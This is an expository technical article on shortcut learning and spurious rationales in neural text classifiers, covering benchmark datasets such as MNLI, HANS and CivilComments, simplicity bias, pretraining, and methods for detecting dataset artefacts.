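# Shortcut learning and spurious rationales in neural text classifiers, and their effect on generalisation

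## What shortcuts and rationales are

A text classifier is a program that assigns labels to text, such as marking an email as spam or an online comment as toxic. Most are now neural networks that learn the task from examples people have labelled. They can learn something other than what their builders intended. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of film reviews, where the name Spielberg often appears in favourable reviews because many of Steven Spielberg's films have been well received. A classifier that treats the name as praise will do well on reviews of those films but can misjudge reviews of a bad one. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut.

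Many classifiers can produce a rationale, the part of the text offered as the reason for a prediction. This can help people catch shortcuts, since a person who sees "Spielberg" marked as the reason can immediately recognise the problem. The check can fail if the rationale does not match what the classifier used, or if the reader finds poor evidence convincing.

### Training, testing and new data

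To train a classifier, developers collect texts *x* with their labels *y* and choose a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network *f* until the average loss over all *n* examples is as small as possible:

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

This formula contains no information about why a text has its label. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that the examples are all pooled, and the network uses whatever correlations hold across that pool.

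Developers then test the network on examples they held back. Usually they split the data at random, so this is an in-distribution test, in which the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data from a different distribution, such as another website, a later year or a different population of writers. Researchers also call a subset of the data with its own local patterns an "environment". Grunenwald and colleagues contrast formal book reviews with informal tweets, where the task is the same but the vocabulary, style and biases differ. Environments matter for the study of shortcuts because an accidental correlation can be strong in one and weak or reversed in another, while the relation between the label and the text that determines it stays the same.

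The standard definition of a shortcut uses these two kinds of test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a network might learn by the tests they pass. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on held-out examples from the same distribution, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on the training data and on those held-out examples but fails on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The intended solution works on all three.

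Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns the positions, so it does very well on new pictures laid out the same way but drops to random guessing when position no longer matches shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked in-distribution, since the moons are smaller. Even a high score on an in-distribution test therefore doesn't show which of these rules the network has learned. Geirhos and colleagues concede that what counts as the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people usually have firm expectations.

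### A beer review as an example

*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the same problem in text. A reviewer describes a gueuze, a sour Belgian beer, under separate headings and scores each aspect. The classifier has to predict whether the smell score is positive. Under "smell", the reviewer reports barnyard funk, earthy aromas, grass and lemon peel. The palate comments mention more funk, as well as sourness, citrus and oak. Overall, the reviewer finds the beer funky, earthy, crisp and easy to drink.

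A classifier could get the smell label right from any of these three passages, because beers that smell good tend to taste good and the overall verdict partly reflects the smell. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) reports an average correlation of 63.5% between the aspect scores on the website BeerAdvocate, and 79.1% for the most closely related pair. Chang and colleagues construct a small probability model in which each of the three passages predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, so predictive accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the smell passage.

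Yet only the smell passage determines the smell label. If the reviewer had complained of a thin, watery body but made the same comments about smell, the correct smell label would be unchanged. The link between the palate comments and the smell score is therefore a spurious correlation, which is a statistical link between a feature of the text and the label that does not come from what determines the label. Wang and Culotta apply a similar test to single words. They count a word's correlation with the label as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in assigning the label, as is the case for "wonderful" but not for "Spielberg".

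It helps to keep spurious correlations and shortcuts apart, because the first belong to the data and the second to a trained model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, make this separation formal. They define a spurious correlation as a pair of a label *y* and an attribute *a* for which

P(*Y* = *y* | *A* = *a*) ≠ P(*Y* = *y*),

so that knowing the attribute changes the odds of the label. (Taken alone, the inequality would let in "wonderful" as well. Someone still has to judge that the attribute does not determine the label.) The attributes a model relies on may be only some of those that satisfy the definition. When Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten such features of one dataset, they found that BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, relied on nine of them. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT trained on the same data, relied on six.

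In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a shortcut can lower accuracy. They swapped the roles in the beer example, so that the palate rating was the target and the aroma comments were the distraction. They joined each palate review in the training data to an aroma review with the same rating. BERT then scored 91.2% on test reviews built the same way, but 69.5% on test reviews where the two ratings always disagreed. A model that used only the aroma comments would have scored close to zero on the second test, so BERT was clearly using the palate comments too. Shortcut use is often partial like this, which makes it harder to spot.

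### Rationales and their three properties

Lei and colleagues define a rationale as a selection of words from a text that is short enough for a person to read and sufficient to yield nearly the same prediction as the whole text. In their example, the rationale for a five-star rating of a beer's look is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". A rationale can also be an explanation in the model's own words, which is common with large language models, but here the term means selected text unless stated otherwise.

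People ask three different things of a rationale, and it can have any one of the properties without the others.

A rationale is *faithful* if it shows what the model used to make its prediction, so even a model that works badly can have a faithful rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation simplifies the computation it describes, and that researchers should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

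A rationale is *plausible* if people find it convincing. Researchers usually measure this by how much the rationale overlaps with the words human annotators marked.

A rationale is *causal* if it consists of the text that determines the correct label. In the beer review, that is the smell passage, regardless of how a model uses it. A *spurious* rationale consists of text that predicts the label without determining it. The palate passage can be short and sufficient in Lei and colleagues' sense and still be spurious.

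Readers cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if readers already knew how the model reached its answer, they would not need the explanation. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats usefulness to the reader as a further quality, separate from both faithfulness and plausibility.

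Whether a rationale is faithful and whether it is causal or spurious matter most in combination for someone looking for shortcuts. The table shows each combination for the smell task.

| Rationale | Text it marks | Text the model used | What a reader concludes | Does the reader notice the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and causal | Smell | Smell | The model judges smell by the smell comments. This is right. | There is none to notice. |
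| Faithful and spurious | Palate | Palate | The model judges smell by the palate comments. This is right. | Yes, if the reader realises that palate does not settle the smell score. |
| Unfaithful and causal | Smell | Palate | The model judges smell by the smell comments. This is wrong. | No. The rationale hides it. |
| Unfaithful and spurious | Palate | Overall verdict | The model judges smell by the palate comments. This is wrong. | The reader suspects a shortcut, but the wrong one. |

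Plausibility is separate from the distinctions in the table. People tend to be convinced by text that determines the label, so an unfaithful but causal rationale will usually look excellent, which makes it the most dangerous of the four. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

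A faithful but spurious rationale is much more useful, though only to a reader who notices that it is spurious. Most people would notice that a comment about lactic sourness on the tongue is an odd reason for a smell score. Fewer would object to the overall verdict as a reason, because it calls the beer funky and earthy, which could easily describe its smell.

### The main datasets and two measures

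Research on shortcuts in text often uses the same few datasets. Two of them concern natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The larger is MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of English. The premises come from existing texts, and paid crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. The training set covers only five of the genres, so the other five provide a mild OOD test.

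HANS is a much harsher test. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated its 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs from templates to catch models that predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. Such a model will decide that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". The four models they trained on MNLI, including BERT, mostly scored below 10% on the pairs where this sort of rule gives the wrong answer, compared with 50% for guessing.

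CivilComments-WILDS tests whether a classifier treats the mere mention of a demographic identity as a sign of toxicity, a shortcut with more obvious social harms. The dataset is part of *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, and contains 450,000 comments on online articles. Crowd workers judged whether each comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any of eight identities, such as Muslim, female or Black.

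Average accuracy can hide that problem, so researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, which is the lowest accuracy in any group when the test examples are divided by label and attribute. Suppose a smell classifier is tested on 1,000 beer reviews. In two groups of 450, one positive and one negative, the palate comments agree with the smell label, and the classifier gets 441 right in each. Another 50 reviews combine a good smell with a poor palate, and it gets 20 of them right. The last 50 combine a poor smell with a good palate, and it gets 15 right. Its overall accuracy is 91.7% (917 reviews), but its worst-group accuracy is 30% (15 out of 50).

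The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can be wide on real data too. CivilComments-WILDS has 16 groups, one for each pairing of an identity with a label (they overlap, since a comment can mention several identities). *WILDS* reports that standard training gives an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. Later methods improve worst-group accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava matched the 70.1% of an earlier method that needs hand-labelled groups, without using the identity annotations.

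The other two datasets are collections of reviews in which people have marked the relevant text. BeerAdvocate has about 1.5 million beer reviews with a separate score for each aspect. In 994 of them, annotators recorded which aspect each sentence discusses. HotelReview consists of TripAdvisor reviews scored for location, cleanliness and service. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) had annotators mark rationales in 200 reviews for each of these aspects in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*.

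*Rationale F1* measures how well the tokens (words or pieces of words) a model selected match those human annotators marked. Precision is the share of the selected tokens that the annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' tokens that the model selected. F1 is their harmonic mean. Say a review has 150 tokens, the annotators marked 20, and the model selected 15, of which 12 fall inside the marked text. Precision is 12/15 = 0.80 and recall is 12/20 = 0.60, so F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60) ≈ 0.69. Papers often multiply F1 by 100. They also report sparsity, the share of the input that the model selected, here 15/150 or 10%.

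Rationale F1 measures agreement with human annotators. A model that used the palate passage and accurately marked it as its rationale would score zero if the annotators had marked only the smell passage. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee a high F1. In the basic method of Lei and colleagues, one network selects text and another classifies from that selection alone. In one result that *FR* (2022) lists for hotel location, this method reached 97.5% accuracy but an F1 of only 47.1.

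A gap like that may be evidence of a shortcut, but the annotations are also incomplete. *You Only Forward Once* (2023) finds sentences in the hotel data that support the label but that annotators left unmarked. For cleanliness, the annotators had marked the concluding sentences, while the model also selected descriptions of specific behaviour. Rationale F1 therefore penalises a model for selecting some text that is good evidence for the label.

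## Why training favours shortcuts

### How spurious correlations enter a dataset

A classifier can learn a shortcut only if its training data contain a spurious correlation. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two sources of such correlations, a common cause and selection. Grunenwald and colleagues build on this framework and add a third source, in which the label produces the feature.

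When someone knows the label before writing a text, the label can influence the wording and so create a feature that predicts it. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the main natural language inference datasets this way, producing an entailed, a contradictory and a neutral one for each premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that many workers wrote contradictions by adding a negation such as "not" or "nobody". They often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose, such as "to help provide for her family" for a woman selling bamboo sticks, and entailed ones by replacing specific words with general ones.

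The instructions probably encouraged some of the annotators' habits. The guidelines for SNLI, the predecessor of MNLI, gave the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" were later among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI. Because of such habits, a simple classifier shown only the hypotheses got 67% of the labels right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, also found similar patterns in a dataset that physicians annotated, where contradictions often negated the premise or asserted that the patient was in good health.

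Gururangan and colleagues point out that the problem is the mix of examples. Each example can still be correct. Negation is spurious here because its link with contradiction comes largely from how these workers wrote, and other writers may use "not" in sentences that the premise entails. A feature can be produced by the label without being spurious, as when a reviewer's good opinion of a film produces the word "wonderful".

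A feature can be correlated with the label because the two share a common cause. A skilled brewer makes beers that smell and taste good, so praise for the palate is correlated with a high smell score, although neither causes the other. Similarly, in the Spielberg example, the choice of director affects both a film's quality and the name that appears in its reviews.

The way examples are selected for a dataset can create a correlation between two things that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose a website has 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic and 100 contain a link. Ten are both, so comments with and without links are equally likely to be toxic. Readers report every toxic comment to the moderators, and a spam filter sends them every comment with a link. Developers then build a dataset from the 190 comments the moderators saw. Only 10 of the 100 comments with a link are toxic, but all 90 without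 a link are. A classifier could label 180 of the 190 correctly by treating comments with links as harmless and the rest as toxic.

### The best rule on the training data

Standard training uses these correlations because they lower the loss. Suppose half the training texts are positive and half are negative. Every text contains a shortcut feature, which matches the label in 90% of texts, and a genuine signal, which matches it in 80%. Their errors are independent given the label. For 1,000 texts, the numbers are as follows.

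| | Genuine signal right | Genuine signal wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut right | 720 | 180 |
| Shortcut wrong | 80 | 20 |

The two features disagree in 260 texts, and the shortcut is right in 180 of them. The most accurate rule is therefore to always follow the shortcut, which is right 90% of the time.

A classifier that outputs probabilities arrives at the same rule by weighing the evidence. Let *s* be +1 if the shortcut points to the positive label and −1 if it points to the negative one, and let *g* be the same for the genuine signal. The best weight for each is the logarithm of its odds of being right, ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 for the shortcut and ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 for the genuine signal:

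log-odds of positive = 2.20*s* + 1.39*g*

Because 2.20 is larger than 1.39, the genuine signal never changes the decision. It only changes the classifier's confidence, which is 97% when the two signals agree and 69% when they disagree.

If the link reverses in new data, so that the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 10% because it still follows the shortcut. A classifier that used only the genuine signal would have scored 80% on both the training data and the new data. But its training loss would have been about twice as high (0.50 instead of 0.25, using the standard logarithmic loss), so minimising that loss favours the classifier that follows the shortcut.

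Real texts usually contain more than one genuine cue, so accuracy falls less when the shortcut's link to the label reverses. Two independent cues that are each right 80% of the time have a combined weight of 2.77, enough to outweigh the shortcut when both oppose it. Accuracy then drops from 93% to 67% with the reversal. Zhou and colleagues measured this sort of partial shortcut use in beer reviews.

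Grunenwald and colleagues found a much larger drop in accuracy with real texts. They inserted marker words into book reviews, news articles and film plots so that the marker agreed with the label 70% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. They also corrupted 20% of the labels, so the genuine content could predict the label only about 80% of the time. A linear classifier on top of a fixed language model reached about 81% accuracy in-distribution. When the marker always pointed to the wrong class, accuracy fell to 12% on the book reviews, 15% on the film plots and 42% on the news articles. When the correlation came from a common cause or from selection, accuracy fell to between 21% and 76%. A training objective that penalises unstable correlations did better in all nine tests.

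### The preference for simple features

In the 90/80 example, training favours the shortcut because it is the better predictor. A neural network may also rely on a shortcut that is the worse predictor if it is easier to learn, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, demonstrated an extreme case using a dataset with 50 features. One feature predicted the class with 95% accuracy using a single cut-off. Each of the other 49 was 100% accurate but required six cut-offs, because its values alternated between the classes in seven bands. Networks trained on all 50 features scored about 95%. Randomising the simple feature reduced their accuracy to 50%, while randomising the other 49 made no difference. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100%, which shows that they could use the harder ones.

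Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). Some reliance on a shortcut is statistically justified, as in the 90/80 example, so they measured only how far a network's reliance exceeded that of the best possible classifier. When they made the shortcut much more available by scaling up its share of the input, networks relied on it too much, even though it was right 85% of the time and the genuine feature was right 90% of the time. This bias grew with network depth and was nearly absent in linear models. In images, drawing the shortcut object larger than the other object was enough to produce the bias.

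Both studies used synthetic data and images, so they are only indirect evidence about text. A toy problem in Chiang (2021), *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, is closer to text. Its input has one spurious token and a context that can take up to 500 values and always determines the label. A one-layer network needed about 11,100 training steps to learn the correct rule when the token alone gave 96% accuracy, but about 580 when the token was useless. Networks tended to get stuck for a while at the accuracy that the token alone allowed. Chiang attributes this to the rarity of each context value, which gives the network little to learn from. The same is probably true of language, where a single word can recur in thousands of examples but people express the same meaning in many ways.

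Grunenwald and colleagues found something similar in real biographies. They trained a classifier to tell two professions apart using data in which the person's gender nearly always matched the one typical of the profession, then tested it on data in which this pattern was reversed. Accuracy averaged 28% across five pairs of similar professions, such as physician and nurse, and 58% across five dissimilar pairs, such as DJ and paralegal. The classifier seems to have relied more on gender when the professions themselves were harder to tell apart, though results varied a lot between individual pairs.

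Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, turn simplicity into a definition. They call a rule *r* a shortcut for the intended rule *f* if

*r*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every training input *x*, and |*r*| < |*f*|,

where |*r*| is the number of bits it takes to describe *r*. For example, suppose the task is to recognise strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If the training set contains only strings of up to four characters, the only positive examples are 01 and 0011. A list of these two strings can be shorter than a general rule for comparing the number of 0s and 1s. A learner that picks the shortest rule that fits will choose the list and then reject 000111.

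This definition covers only rules that fit every training example, and most shortcuts in text have exceptions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, allow for exceptions by adding the cost of a rule's errors to the cost of describing it. They model a learner as choosing the rule *p* with the smallest total

*L*(*p*) + *N* · *D*(*p*),

where *L*(*p*) is the length of the rule in bits, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits needed per label because *p* predicts less well than the true probabilities would. Say the genuine rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example. The shortcut is cheaper up to 10,000 examples, and the genuine rule is cheaper after that.

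More data can therefore get rid of a simple shortcut, but it can also do harm. With enough data, learning complicated clues about which environment an example comes from becomes worthwhile, and these clues may fail in a new environment. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on modified images of handwritten digits switched between features as their theory predicts. In the 90/80 example, however, more data of the same kind would not help, because following the shortcut is already the most accurate rule for that distribution.

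### Counterexamples and pretraining

When the genuine rule predicts better than the shortcut, only the training examples on which the shortcut fails show this, and there may be very few of them. For the word-overlap shortcut that HANS tests, the clearest counterexamples in MNLI are pairs with complete overlap but no entailment. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports 727 such pairs among 393,000 training examples. A model that got all of them wrong would lose less than 0.2 percentage points of training accuracy.

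Pretraining on a large amount of unlabelled text helps a model learn from these few examples when developers later fine-tune it (train it further) on the labelled task. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, where a model that always follows the overlap rule scores 50%.

| Model | Accuracy on MNLI (%) | Accuracy on HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 |
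| BERT, base size | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT, large | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa, base size | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa, large | 89.1 | 77.1 |

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. Pretraining helped the models generalise from counterexamples, here non-entailment pairs with high word overlap, but it couldn't replace them. When Tu and colleagues removed the pairs with the highest overlap from the training data, accuracy on HANS fell sharply, and most of the pretrained models were close to 50% once 6.4% of the data was gone. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause such a drop.

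The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on how hard they are. Tu and colleagues ran the same comparison on question pairs from Quora, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Questions made of the same words usually mean the same thing, and the training data contain only 247 counterexamples. The test pairs are also subtler, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" Pretrained models scored between 36% and 43% on the test pairs, about the same as BERT without pretraining (41%).

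Models also learn counterexamples late in training. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI test data levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when in-distribution accuracy levels off may therefore get a model that relies more on the shortcut than it would have after more training.

Chiang offers an explanation of why pretraining helps. BERT is pretrained to predict hidden words from their context, so a model that does this well has, in effect, an estimate of how likely the spurious word is given everything around it. Chiang proves that if the context determines the label and the estimate is perfect, the estimate carries at least as much information about the label as the word itself and is about as easy to learn from, so the model can use the context almost as readily as the word.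 In the toy problem with 500 context values, pretraining cut the number of steps a two-layer network needed from about 1,950 to 860. The proof does not fully account for what happens in practice, because developers fine-tune the whole model and do not use these estimates directly.

The amount of pretraining also matters. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes versions of RoBERTa pretrained on between one million and one billion words. The models learned to represent grammatical features fairly early but needed far more text to prefer them to surface features, such as the presence of a particular word. Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model can be predicted from how easy the feature is to extract after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased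 Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on their work.

### A test with generative classifiers

If classifiers rely on shortcuts because a few easy features are enough to lower the loss, a classifier that has to model the whole text should rely on them less. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this idea in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of the label given the text, whereas a generative classifier learns *p*(*x* | *y*), the probability of the text given the label.

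For text, Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict each token from the label and the tokens before it. To classify a new text, they ran the model once for each possible label and chose the label that made the text most probable, using

log *p*(*x* | *y*) = Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁, *y*).

They trained every model from scratch, so pretraining could not affect the comparison, and tuned the models without information about the shortcuts. Four of their five main benchmarks consist of images. On the fifth, the text dataset CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% with standard training to 61.4% with the generative classifier, while overall in-distribution accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

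The difference was larger when Li and colleagues gave both kinds of classifier the same architecture and number of parameters. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% for the discriminative version and 61.4% for the generative one. They also trained the discriminative version to predict the text without being given the label. Its worst-group accuracy was then 35.4%, so training to model the comments was not enough to explain the generative version's higher accuracy.

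Their measurements of the gradient, which determines how much each example changes the network during training, also fit the explanation. In the discriminative model, the gradient from examples that agreed with the shortcut soon shrank to almost nothing, as expected if the shortcut already fitted them. In the generative model, the gradient from these examples stayed high and was similar to the gradient from examples that went against the shortcut.

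The text results are still weaker evidence than the title suggests. Discriminative training with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples reached 58.1% worst-group accuracy and 90.1% in-distribution accuracy. The generative classifier was 3.3 points more accurate on the worst group, but its in-distribution accuracy was 10.3 points lower. Worst-group accuracy also doesn't directly show which words a model used, and a model can improve it just by labelling more comments as toxic.

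Modelling the whole text can help only if the genuine signal is more reliable than the shortcut. Li and colleagues built a simple dataset in which the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time and the genuine feature could separate the classes perfectly. A linear generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, whereas logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, still gave it substantial weight until it had seen thousands. When they made the genuine feature noisier, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression both in and out of distribution. In the 90/80 example, a generative classifier would learn how often each feature occurs with each label and combine the features using the same weights of 2.20 and 1.39, so its accuracy would also fall to 10%.

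## Finding a dataset's shortcuts and testing whether a model uses them

Before trying to fix a shortcut, a developer has to find out which features of the dataset predict the label without determining it. The trained model may rely on only some of these features, so the developer must also test the model.

### Hiding part of the input

A quick way to check a dataset is to hide something a person would need to choose the label, then train a classifier on the rest. If the classifier still does well, the visible part contains clues to the label. Researchers call this a partial-input baseline. In natural language inference, it usually means training the classifier on the hypothesis without the premise.

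The hypothesis-only classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained on SNLI used only counts of words and pairs of adjacent words. On MNLI it reached 53.9% on genres it had seen in training and 52.3% on new ones, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets with a neural network, which beat the most common label on six. Five of the ten show the range of results.

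| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them for a given label | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MNLI | Crowd workers wrote them for a given label | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Templates filled from an older dataset | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| DPR | Pronouns replaced with possible referents | 50.0 | 50.0 |

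On SPR, the network without premises even beat the best published result for a system that had them (80.6%).

Datasets written by language models instead of crowd workers have the same problem. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. A hypothesis-only BERT classifier scored 96% on hypotheses by GPT-4, 91% on those by Llama 2 and 86% on those by Mistral 7B, compared with 72% on those by people. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 45,000 contradictions. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, so GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain many of the same patterns as the workers', but more consistently. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may write more varied hypotheses, but the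 check is easy enough to run on any generated dataset.

The same idea works for multiple-choice tests. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a toolkit that looks for shortcuts by having three large language models answer each item from the answer options alone and taking a majority vote.

A low score from a partial-input classifier does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts, because some shortcuts are visible only in the full input. For example, a classifier given only the hypothesis cannot use word overlap between the hypothesis and the premise. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives a subtler example. When the hypothesis is that a boy is crying and the premise mentions a camera, the label is contradiction, presumably because children smile for photographs. The hypothesis alone does not reveal the label, because other premises do describe a crying boy.

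A high score from a hypothesis-only classifier also does not prove that a model trained on the full input takes the shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test data into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. But a model that used only those clues would have scored close to zero on the hard examples, and these may also be harder for other reasons.

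Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They took SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she walks the ox in a green field, contradicts the hypothesis. The new premise, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara, entails it. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

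RoBERTa was right on about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs. It did best when the label changed from contradiction to entailment (90%) and worst when it changed from neutral to entailment (42%), though there were only 50 pairs of each kind. So the model usually used the premise, even on pairs where it could have predicted the original label from the hypothesis alone. The 42% accuracy suggests that it still relied heavily on the hypothesis in some cases.

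### Counting words

A partial-input baseline shows that there are clues but not what they are. The simplest way to find them is to count how often each word appears with each label. In the SNLI data that Proebsting and Poliak used, for example, "sleeping" appears 1,747 times, and 84% of the time the label is contradiction. (Most SNLI premises describe photographs of people doing something, so a sleeping person contradicts nearly all of them.)

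A ranking by percentage puts too much weight on rare words, since a word that appears once always has a single label 100% of the time. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, therefore use a statistic that also takes account of how often the word occurs:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p̂* is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and *p*₀ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label. With three equally common labels, *p*₀ is 1/3.

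Suppose a word occurs in 400 examples and 45% of them are neutral. The difference from the expected share is 0.45 − 0.333 = 0.117. The denominator is √((1/3 × 2/3)/400) = 0.0236, so *z* = 4.95. A word that occurs in only 20 examples, 60% of them neutral, has a *z* of 2.53. Its percentage is more extreme, but the evidence that the difference isn't due to chance is weaker.

When developers test many words, some will look significant by chance. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so testing each at the usual 1% level would produce around 280 false alarms for each label. Gardner and colleagues divide the 1% by the number of words, which raises the threshold to a *z* of about 4.96. The word that appears in 400 examples, 45% of them with the same label, falls just below this threshold. If it appeared in 1,000 examples with the same percentage, it would easily pass, with a *z* of 7.8.

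Many words in SNLI pass this test, including some that a search for extreme percentages would miss. The two words most strongly associated with the neutral label are "for" and "to", which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose to make a neutral hypothesis.

Gardner and colleagues then tested whether a trained model had learned these associations by giving it one-word inputs. For a model trained on SNLI, the predicted probability of entailment was 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly associated with entailment than for the 50 least associated. The differences were 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. As they acknowledge, a one-word input is very unnatural, and the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

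### Whether every correlation is suspect

The *z*-statistic can show that a correlation exists but can't show whether it is spurious. Gardner and colleagues argue that for tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, so the distinction doesn't matter. Even "amazing" can appear in a negative review, as part of a negation or a sarcastic remark. A competent reader works out the sentiment from how the words combine, so in a fair test of that ability, no word should predict the label by itself.

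They also explain why real datasets always fall short of this. A person collecting data might start with 200 sentences containing "amazing", half from positive reviews and half from negative ones, find the negative ones slightly odd, and discard 20 of them. Then 100 of the remaining 180 sentences, or 56%, are positive. In general, if the collector discards a share *r* of the sentences with the unexpected label, the expected label makes up 1/(2 − *r*) of those that remain.

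With 180 sentences, *z* is only 1.5, which could easily be due to chance, but with 18,000 sentences collected in the same way it is 14.9. Collecting more data in this way doesn't reduce the bias, and it gives a model more evidence to learn the bias from.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this definition groups together very different correlations. Suppose reviewers in some dataset like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive reviews. It is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" also doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

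Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that a word such as "pizza" can predict the label without affecting it, and that a word can also affect the label without predicting it. For an example of the second case, suppose every review calls a dish either "delicious" or "disappointing", with or without a "not". If reviewers use "not" half the time, whatever their opinion, "delicious" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews. It therefore has no correlation with the label, yet swapping it for "disappointing" always reverses the meaning.

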